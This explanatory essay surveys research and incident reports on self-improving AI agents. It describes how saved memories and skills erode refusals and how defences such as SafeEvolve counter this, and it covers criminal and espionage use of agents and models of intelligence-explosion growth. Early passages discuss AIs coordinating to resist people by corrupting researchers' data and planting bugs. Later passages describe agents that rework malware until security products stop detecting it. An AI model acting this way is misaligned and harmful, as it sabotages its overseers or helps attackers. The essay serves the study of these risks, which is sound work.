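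Building a successor may be worthwhile for an AI even if there is a real risk that the successor won't share its goal. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 100 if it builds a successor that shares the goal, and nothing if the successor does not. Building the successor is the better bet whenever the chance that it will share the goal is above 10%. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has even less to lose by trying, and Salib himself notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

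Salib says that whether an AI would recognise the risk in time depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor (giving it the right goal). He argues that recognising the risk is easiest and aligning a successor hardest, so an AI would see the danger before it could create it, and would then wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. His evidence was that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at AI research.

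AI systems have since become much more useful in research, as Anthropic's figures for Claude show. These gains don't refute Salib's prediction, because he excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, but that exclusion may leave out much of the self-improvement now under way. Agents that save useful procedures do so because a developer built a loop that keeps whatever worked, and the loop runs whether or not the agent understands any danger. This looks more like another of his six orders, in which AI improves itself before it recognises the risk. He considers that order unlikely, but rates the danger as moderate or high if he is wrong.

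Salib's claim about joint resistance is the least convincing. He suggests that AIs could cooperate by showing one another their code, that exact copies could predict one another, and that only a few AIs would need to coordinate at first. But showing code helps only if the other AI can understand the relevant parts, as Salib concedes in a footnote, and he has already argued that an AI can't read even its own goals. The AIs would also have to stop people from building better models. He imagines them corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code, so the resistance could itself do harm.

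Even if Salib is right, an agent that declines to improve itself keeps whatever goal and abilities it already has.

### How caution wears away

Experiments on current agents have looked at whether an agent behaves worse after it improves itself, which is a simpler question than whether it preserves its goals. Shao and colleagues tested this separately for changes to the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

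To test changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues compared versions from before and after self-training. In one method, a model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from whether the solutions are correct. All four models trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, became less safe. The researchers also repeated the training on two of the smaller models and measured them every 10 steps for 200 steps. The share of safe answers to harmful requests fell gradually, although the training data the models generated contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. The computer-using agent that stopped refusing harmful instructions after self-training also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

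The memory experiment used a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model. The agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. Shao and colleagues then gave it requests for malicious code from a standard set of 160. Without the saved strategies, it refused 99.4% of them and carried out 0.6%. With the strategies, and with the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

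An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find a better workflow for coding. The winning design combined three independent attempts. The combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which may also be the most harmful one when the request is malicious.

Shao and colleagues then tried simple reminders. They told the agent with the memory to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and they told the combining step in the workflow to pay attention to safety. Both reminders helped, but neither restored the original behaviour:

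| What changed | Harmful requests | Before | After | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds too freely, the agent's behaviour stayed about the same until it collapsed at round 60, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing unusual. A single unreasonable refund, granted between rounds 50 and 60, triggered the collapse when it earned a high rating.

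In 40 hand-written cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading models memories of past actions and the ratings those actions had earned. Several, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the ratings against the interests of the user or the business more than 60% of the time. None did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

Each of the 25 tool tests began with a harmless task for which an agent might write a tool. The agent then got a similar task in which a carelessly written or used tool would create a security problem. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the tests. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool for finding names, phone numbers and other personal details in customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool missed ages and postcodes, which could be enough to identify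 a patient.

Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused 7.28% of the time, and 69.0% of the time when told to judge the project's safety first. The agents weren't compared with earlier, safer versions of themselves, so these figures measure carelessness more than a decline in safety. Carelessness does more harm in a self-improving agent because the agent keeps the tool.

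### What harmless experience teaches

Experience from harmless work, such as ordinary programming, could make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests, such as writing malware. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of agents built on seven models. The agents saved experience from harmless tasks only and were then given harmful requests. In one set of web-browsing tasks, the share of harmful requests that the agent carried out rose from 17% to 23% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o. All seven models got worse on all three sets of tests.

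Input length alone can affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the saved experience with extra description of the same length in the agent's instructions. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests with no experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the extra description, so the content of the experience evidently mattered.

Retrieving more records of completed tasks at once made an agent less safe, even though each record was harmless. One proposed explanation is that these records contain many examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. When the memory also held refusals, agents refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

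Zhao and colleagues studied household tasks on which the agent's behavior had gone from safe to unsafe. They found that 18% to 39% of these changes, depending on the model, happened mainly because the saved examples showed the agent how to format its output. Before that, the agent had looked safe partly because it wasn't competent enough to do what the user asked.

### From a bad lesson to new harm

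The experiments so far mostly measured how agents respond to harmful requests. A skill, which is a procedure that an agent saves for later tasks, can also cause harm when the request is innocent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill misevolution and divides it into three "gates". At the authoring gate, the agent writes an unsafe procedure into a skill. At the retrieval gate, the agent retrieves that skill for a later task. At the execution gate, the agent follows it and causes harm. A defence could work at any of these gates.

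The researchers wrote 525 tasks and arranged them in 25 episodes of 21. Each episode had three rounds of three malicious tasks followed by three related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The agent could update its library of skills after each group of three tasks, except the last. The researchers wiped everything else after each task, including the conversation and the files, so past tasks could influence later ones only through the library. For comparison, the same agents did the same tasks without saving anything.

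Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent programs and methods for creating skills, all running on MiniMax-M2.7. They paired each of four programs (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five methods, and also tested Hermes with its built-in method. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). Agents that saved nothing caused almost no harm in the new session.

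One case involved hooks in Git, a program developers use to track changes to code. A hook is a small script that Git runs automatically at certain moments. In an early, malicious task, the user asked Claude Code for a hook that would collect local settings files, which often contain passwords, and send them to an address described as the team's. The user also asked for this to become the standard convention. Claude Code wrote the hook whether or not it could save skills. When it could, it then turned its work into a reusable skill for "config sync".

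Many tasks later, in the new session, a user asked for the standard Git hooks for a fresh copy of a project, including the "house config-sync". The agent without saved skills wrote a script that copied local templates and sent nothing out. The agent with the library retrieved its skill and wrote a hook that sent the project's private settings to an outside address. Both versions completed the job the user asked for. An AI judge gave the skill 5 out of 5 for unsafe content. It also gave 4 out of 5 for how legitimate the unsafe step looked, so a busy reviewer could easily have approved it.

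Mao and colleagues deliberately worded the final request in their harmless tasks so that the agent would be likely to look for a saved convention. Their rates of harm therefore don't indicate how often such harm would occur in normal work.

The effect depended on malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience made their agents more likely to obey harmful requests, because Mao and colleagues looked for harm that nobody in the new session had requested.

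A few malicious tasks seem to be enough to increase harm in a new session. In two of the combinations, harm averaged 16.0% after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The size of the increase is uncertain because the 16.0% is unexpectedly high. A library with no tasks behind it should be empty, and agents without skills caused almost no harm in the main experiment. In some other cases, an agent caused harm without any record that it had retrieved an unsafe skill. Either the records were incomplete or the judge had passed an unsafe skill, so the gates are harder to observe than expected from the design.

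Saving skills often made the agents more useful as well. In 12 of the 15 combinations that caused harm in the new session, the agent completed more of that session's tasks than it did without skills. A company that compared agents only by how much work they finished would tend to prefer those with unsafe libraries.

### Removing the unsafe steps

Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks skills when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them. When the agent proposes a skill, an AI critic reads it along with its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1, and marks the unsafe passages. Another AI step then deletes those passages or narrows a rule that is too general, but it may not add anything. SafeEvolve accepts the shortened skill only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, SafeEvolve puts the original in the library with the critic's findings attached.

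When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by estimated usefulness minus risk. A skill with usefulness 0.9 and risk 0.5 scores 0.4, so it loses to one with usefulness 0.6 and risk 0.1, which scores 0.5. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve marks every skill the agent retrieved for that task. It retires a skill after two marks, or when the skill's risk reaches 0.6. This depends on a person or program noticing the harm. An AI judge did that in the experiments, but theft of settings files can go unnoticed in an ordinary company.

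The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two methods of writing skills. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, and retrieval of unsafe skills fell from 35.3% to 8.7%. During the learning stage, the agent completed about as many harmless tasks as before. In the new session, however, the share of tasks it completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, because the deletions also removed steps that later tasks needed. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP first tries each shortened skill on a few harmless tasks and rejects it if it no longer works well enough. The study also compared SafeEvolve with two existing security add-ons, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and with a control that retired skills for being unhelpful but never checked their safety:

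| Protection | Harm in the new session | Tasks completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness checks only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve has the lowest rate of harm, with six harmful tasks out of 150, but SecureClaw has only seven out of 150, and its agents completed 90 tasks compared with 61 for SafeEvolve's. On these numbers, most users would be better off with SecureClaw, which relies on fixed rules.

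The control did surprisingly well on average, but its results differed greatly between the two methods of writing skills. With one method, it reduced harm from 28.0% to zero. With the other, harm rose slightly, from 14.7% to 16.0%, whereas SafeEvolve reduced it to 6.7%. Removing unhelpful skills is evidently not enough when the unsafe skills are also helpful.

None of these protections did much to stop the agent from carrying out malicious tasks. SafeEvolve limits what the agent learns from an attack, but the agent still carried out 66% of the malicious tasks with it, compared with 70% without it.

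### Habits that persist and goals that agents defend

These experiments cover only short stretches of self-improvement. The coding agent went through three rounds, the workflow search went through 20, and Mao and colleagues' libraries went through six updates. Zhao and colleagues ran some agents for more than 800 steps and found that safety kept declining, but only the agents' memory changed. Many of the models are small, and all are old or modest by the standards of late 2026. A current model might lose less of its caution, or it might turn a bad lesson into a more effective skill.

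The tasks were also simulated, and AI judges decided most of the outcomes. Mao and colleagues checked their main judge of harm against three people on 450 cases, and it agreed with the majority in 93.3% of them. That is accurate enough to distinguish 21% from 4%, but not to rank two protections whose results differ by one task.

Nothing in these results shows an agent protecting its goal. The agents saved and reused what had worked, but they did not compare a proposed change with their goal and reject it. They most resemble what Everitt and colleagues call the ignorant agent, which changes itself without predicting how it will behave afterwards. This is only an analogy, since a language model doesn't calculate an explicit utility.

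The results, if anything, count against goal preservation in current agents. If refusing to write malware was one of the coding agent's goals, the agent made no attempt to preserve it and lost nearly half of its refusals after three rounds of ordinary work. But Omohundro's argument was about much more advanced systems, so experiments like these can neither confirm nor refute it.

If an agent has only learned an unsafe procedure from a bad lesson, a person who finds it in the skill library can delete it, and the agent will not write it again unless another bad lesson teaches it to. An agent that was defending a goal might hide the procedure or restore it later. SafeEvolve's deletions don't test whether an agent would do this, because the agent has no control over them. A proper test would be to offer an agent a change that improves its performance but replaces its goal, explain what the change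 will do, and let the agent decline.

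## People who give such agents harmful goals on purpose

When a person wants the harm, it hardly matters whether the agent would protect a harmful goal by itself, because the person can repeat the goal at the start of every task, restore a skill that somebody deleted, and discard any version of the agent that starts to refuse. AI companies' reports on criminals and spies who use agents show the agents doing a growing share of the work in cases from 2025 and 2026, but there is much less evidence that the agents got better at it.

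### What self-improvement adds to misuse

Even an agent that never improves itself can help a criminal, because it supplies skills he lacks and he can run many copies at once. A self-improving agent can also use what it learned from one victim on the next. Suppose a fraudster writes to 1,000 pensioners a week and 2 of them send money. If an agent writes to 10,000 for him, 20 send money at the same rate. If the agent also saves notes on which stories worked, and the notes double its success rate, 40 do. The fraudster does no extra work and doesn't need to know why the new stories are better.

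The feedback in this example is unusually good because a thief can count the money or check whether a stolen password works. An honest employer may struggle to design a score that measures what the business needs.

Technical skill already seems to matter less than it did. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they organise their agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and breached at least 14.

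In another case from the same report, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method that had worked, with small changes for each company. The people in the group could have reused the method without an agent's help, as criminals always have. But an agent that saves a method as a skill makes reuse faster, and nobody has to remember the method.

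### What different people can change

How much a person can do with a self-improving agent depends on which of its four parts they can change and on who can stop them.

| Person | What they can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosted model | Usually memory, tools and workflow | The provider can refuse requests and close the account |
| User of an open-weight model | All four parts, including the model | Computing power, and a somewhat weaker model |
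| Thief of model weights | All four parts, with a leading model | Computing power, the need to hide, and the lack of the developer's own harness |
| Insider at a laboratory | All four parts, and perhaps the training of the next model | Colleagues, access controls and monitoring |

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so its customers usually can't alter the weights. They can still use it to run self-improving agents, many of which change only their notes, tools and workflow. Some attackers steal API keys, which work like passwords and let a program use a paid AI service. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at someone else's expense, and that the key also hides the thief, because the activity appears to come from its owner.

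A person with an open-weight model can also retrain it. The fraudster could train his model on the messages that brought in money, just as the small firm could retrain its invoice agent on corrected invoices. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. It describes their safeguards as relatively easy to remove and links powerful open-weight models to many misuse incidents. The gap may stay small partly because some developers copy closed models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models, of copying Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

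Someone who stole the weights of a leading model would have the same freedom with no gap. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) expects AI research to speed up mainly through systems that combine models with a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful. The Russian-speaking group came closest to this kind of theft. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

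An insider could give an agent a harmful goal without having to steal anything. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that rogue employees, as well as misaligned agents, could cause harm from inside a laboratory that has automated much of its research. They recommend tools to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power without permission. These tools might also catch an employee's secret project. None of the cases described below involves an insider.

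### From ChaosGPT to self-rewriting malware

In April 2023, an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It was a version of Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with web search and a memory. ChaosGPT looked up the most powerful nuclear bomb ever tested, posted threats on Twitter and tried to get another AI model to help, but that model refused. ChaosGPT ran mostly by itself and saved notes, but the notes did not make it more dangerous.

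Agents were much more capable by 2025. That August, Anthropic warned that criminals were using AI models to carry out attacks, not just to get advice. In one case, criminals used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. Claude made some of the decisions, such as which data to take and how much money to demand, but people ran the campaign.

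In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so the attackers had to check its results. There is no sign that the agents in either campaign improved themselves.

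Some malware rewrites itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program designed to request new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model. One variant was designed to do this every hour. Antivirus software often recognises malware by fixed patterns in the code, so a rewritten copy may go undetected.

This resembles self-improvement but lacks the feedback. As Google describes it, PROMPTFLUX doesn't check whether a rewrite helped, so the next version could be worse. It has the θ and f of the update rule but no r. The program was also unfinished. In one version, its developer had disabled the function that updates the code, and Google found that the malware could not yet break into a device or network.

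A hacking group backed by the Russian government used a second program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in 2025. It prompted an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting documents, then ran them without any check. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL could act without a person typing each command, but it did not learn from the results. Later samples were better disguised, presumably because its developers had kept working on it.

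### What agents did in 2026

The closest thing to self-improvement in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes from a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Unlike PROMPTFLUX, the group's AI agents used feedback. They monitored whether security products detected the group's malware, and when one did, they kept altering the malware until none did.

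It meets a broad definition of self-improvement, because the agents changed their own tools in response to results. But the changes mainly restored the malware's ability to evade detection after defenders had learned to recognise it. The agents followed saved skills, which a person refined when needed. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is at most weak self-improvement, in which the method of improving stays the same.

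A Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose members were undergraduates, used agents to search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. The agents built a knowledge base, used it to choose what to test, and kept a memory between sessions. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The agents may well have become better at finding flaws with experience, but without a comparison of early and late results, nobody can tell whether they improved or just kept looking.

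Criminals also automated a great deal. Agents did nearly all the work when one affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, collected login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Across the cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic cautions that more autonomy does not always mean more harm, since a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

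In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, meaning code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. Google believed AI had helped the criminals find the flaw and write the code, which would make this the first such case it had identified. The criminals planned a mass attack, but Google found the exploit and may have prevented its use.

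Google also analysed PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the screen and uses the model's output to decide where to tap. It can therefore operate a phone without a person guiding each step. It does not improve itself, although its operators can remotely replace parts such as its API keys.

Fraud was less autonomous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the victims. Human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, later pressed them for larger and larger payments. No part of the scheme appears to have improved itself. The scammers' messages suggested that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

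None of these cases clearly shows a criminal running an agent that makes itself more capable over time. The two espionage operations come closest, but in both the improvement was limited or unmeasured. AI companies mostly see misuse of their own models, so they could miss an agent that improves itself on private computers. The evidence may also become outdated quickly. In the title of a later edition of the tracker, published on November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group says that agentic threat activity "crosses a significant threshold". An OpenAI researcher quoted in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* expects attackers to copy the way OpenAI's own agents worked together during an intrusion.

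### How safety policies describe the threat

Developers' safety policies mostly address a more ambitious misuse than a hacker's agent that keeps notes: an attacker could use one model to build a better one, which would then do the worst harm. Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 policy that misuse of models that can speed up AI progress could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Clymer and colleagues, who quote this passage, note that policies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also cover risks from AI that improves AI.

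The April 2026 version of Google's framework no longer classes this as purely a misuse risk. It groups AI research ability with misalignment, on the grounds that such ability could make several kinds of danger worse at once. It sets two levels of capability at which Google would require stronger safeguards:

- At the lower level, a model has already helped AI progress accelerate substantially beyond its historical rate.
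- At the higher level, a model can do all the work of any Google research team that is trying to make AI more capable, at roughly the same cost.

Google warns that anyone with unrestricted access to a model at the higher level, and enough computing power, might quickly reach much greater capabilities. That could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. The framework therefore recommends stronger protection against theft for these models than for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. At the lower level, the extra protection may include measures that stop an employee acting alone from accessing the weights. Google considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient against ordinary misuse by insiders.

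The framework lets Google consider what other companies already offer when it decides whether to release a model, which could weaken the rest of the framework. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, but if every company follows it, the least careful one determines how strong everyone's safeguards are. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it says that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

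It is also uncertain whether a small group could ever use a model in this way. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with little computing power and help from only a few people with ordinary technical skills. They call the routes to this rapid improvement speculative and say that AI may never cross the threshold. If it did, theft would become much more serious, because a stolen system could keep improving.

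### How well the counterarguments hold

Criminals may have little use for a self-improving agent when ordinary methods work. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and most relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who added AI to their existing routines instead of designing new ones around it. OpenAI also saw AI-written posts from the same batch get either tens of thousands of views or almost none, apparently depending on how popular the posting accounts were.

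This probably helps explain why criminals have made so little use of self-improvement. Newer evidence has weakened a stronger version of the argument. In October 2025, OpenAI saw no evidence that its models were giving attackers new offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Within a year, Google and Anthropic described attackers who had used AI to find previously unknown flaws.

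The argument is not very reassuring for open-weight models. If ordinary methods are enough, a model several months behind the best can automate them. PROMPTSTEAL used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2025.

The cost of computing power is a much bigger obstacle to training a new model than to improving an agent's notes and tools. A thief with stolen weights would still need a great many chips to train a more capable successor, and the chips would be hard to hide. By contrast, saving a skill costs almost nothing. Attackers who use hosted models can also make someone else pay, as the French-speaking activist did by running a campaign for a month on stolen API keys. Stolen keys let an attacker use a model but would not normally let them retrain it.

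Open-weight models vary in how much they cost to use. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested open models ranging from 27 billion to about a trillion parameters. The smallest can run on a single powerful graphics card, while the largest needs a group of specialised chips. A criminal can also rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company.

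Defenders have the same technology. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one Google agent that finds software flaws and another that repairs them. Defenders can also save what they learn from one attack and share it, which criminals may be less willing to do. But Anthropic argues that the Russian malware operation shifted the burden towards defenders. Attackers used to have to rework their malware slowly by hand after each new detection, but now, at least in theory, their agents can rebuild it faster than defenders can learn to recognise it.

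The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that new models have raised the number of flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a flaw helps defenders only after someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Open weights let defenders study and adapt a model too. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether the spread of powerful AI would help attackers or defenders more.

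Providers can also close accounts, as Anthropic did in the cases it reported. This works best against a customer who depends on one hosted model. Google has seen attackers register new accounts automatically and cycle through them, and OpenAI has found some using several companies' models. In one case, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

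Closing an account also leaves the agent's saved notes, tools and workflow on the criminal's computers. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent wrote its own harness, which still helped when they put different models inside it. A criminal who lost access to one model might likewise keep much of what the agent had learned and use it with another.

A person who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no account that a company could close, and nobody can recall the weights. But many people use these models through hosting companies, which can cut them off. In late 2025, open models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, according to figures cited by Liu and colleagues.

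A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data before releasing the weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute considers this the hardest safeguard to remove after release. But users can still retrain the model, and a self-improving agent might gain some of the missing knowledge through its notes and skills. Google has seen attackers experiment with a ready-made skill that gives a coding agent lessons from more than 85,000 past software flaws.

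## How fast an agent's abilities could grow

None of the agents that criminals and spies used in 2025 and 2026 clearly made itself much more capable. Whether a later agent could do so is part of an older question about machines that design better machines. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI laboratories, where models now do a large share of the research. That research has sped up, but nobody has established whether it can keep speeding up by itself.

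### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design an even better one. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham et al.).

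Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Each machine may be a better designer than the last and still take longer to produce its successor, because the easiest improvements are made first. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Good left open whether the gains in design ability would outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements.

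A small growth model makes the gap easier to see. Let A be the AI's ability, and suppose that its growth rate (the percentage it gains each month) depends on how capable it already is:

growth rate of A = k·Aˢ

Here k sets the initial pace. The exponent s is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much a more capable AI speeds up research, minus the rate at which research gets harder. Each doubling of A takes 2⁻ˢ times as long as the one before. With a first doubling of six months, the model gives these times:

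| s | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6.9 months | 10.4 months | 40 months | 121 months |

When s = 0.2, the formula reaches infinity after about 46 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth of this kind. No real AI could follow the formula to infinity, so s would have to fall at some point.

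The second doubling takes between five and seven months in all three cases, so they would be hard to tell apart at that stage with a noisy measure of progress. By the tenth doubling, they are years apart. Ability can still grow a lot when s is negative. At −0.2, it grows 32-fold in 40 months.

The values of k and s can change separately, which matters for the measurements below. A laboratory that hires twice as many researchers raises k, so it makes faster progress at every level of ability. That alone doesn't make each doubling of ability take less time than the last.

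### Two routes to one threshold

Cunningham and colleagues apply this idea to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when that model was released, and 2026.

One basic model of AI self-improvement has two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms directly make it easier or harder to find better ones. In the second, the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. The elasticity of each link in a loop is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives the loop's strength. In this model, acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

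Suppose that a 1% improvement in existing algorithms directly raises the amount of new improvement found each month by 0.4%. It also makes the AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by another 0.4%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the total is 1.2. Subtracting 1 gives s = 0.2. If the AI were only half as useful in research, the core loop would have a strength of 0.4, the total would be 0.8, and s would be −0.2. In the table, that is the difference between 23 months and 40 months for five doublings. (Strictly, the condition is about algorithms. The AI's capabilities accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving it at the same rate.)

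*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the threshold by another route. Its reproduction number resembles the one epidemiologists use, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is the potential gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If a = 0.5, χ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, then R = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each improvement leads to a bigger one. If AI-written code piles up faster than people can review it and χ drops to 0.3, R falls to 0.75 and successive improvements get smaller.

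The two conditions are equivalent. In the growth model, s = χa − σ, so R is above 1 exactly when s is above 0, which happens exactly when Cunningham and colleagues' total is above 1. Neither threshold corresponds to a particular level of intelligence or requires AI to do the whole job. Under either condition, a laboratory could drop back below the threshold after crossing it.

*Recursive Criticality* adds a delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. The delay limits how fast progress can amplify itself, but doesn't change whether it does. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a small lead over the expected course of progress takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips and researchers the laboratory adds.

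The paper also shows that a group of laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published papers and tools. The combined number is 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass between the laboratories, and a measurement inside only one of them could miss this growth.

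The paper's simulations show most clearly how much the strength of feedback matters. Without feedback, AI reaches roughly human-level ability after 24 years and far surpasses it 72 years later. With the strongest feedback, it reaches that level after four and a half years and far surpasses it less than six months later. Compared with no feedback, even feedback too weak to cross the threshold lets AI reach that level nearly three years sooner and far surpass it about 22 years sooner. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so the simulations use values chosen to illustrate different kinds of growth and are not forecasts.

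### What could hold the loop back

AI may speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model takes 50 days of one kind of computation and 50 days of another, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second kind ten times as efficient, training takes 55 days instead of 100. A hundredfold improvement only reduces the total to 50.5 days. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help like this to cause "growth spurts", which end when the part that AI can't improve takes up nearly all the time.

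A shortage of computing power may limit progress, because researchers have to test their ideas and many tests involve training a model. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. If progress depends strictly on the number of experiments, adding a million AI researchers would not speed it up. But the extra researchers might choose better experiments or learn the same things from smaller ones, and the laboratory would then make more progress with the same chips. Economists call researchers and computing power complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

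*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to determine whether computing power and employees are closer to substitutes or complements at AI companies. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how much computing power each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of computing. The paper measures this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the two inputs are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

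The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power depends on the model. In the basic model it is 2.58, so labour can easily replace computing power. The other model assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current AI models, and that these experiments need more computing power as AI models grow. Its estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

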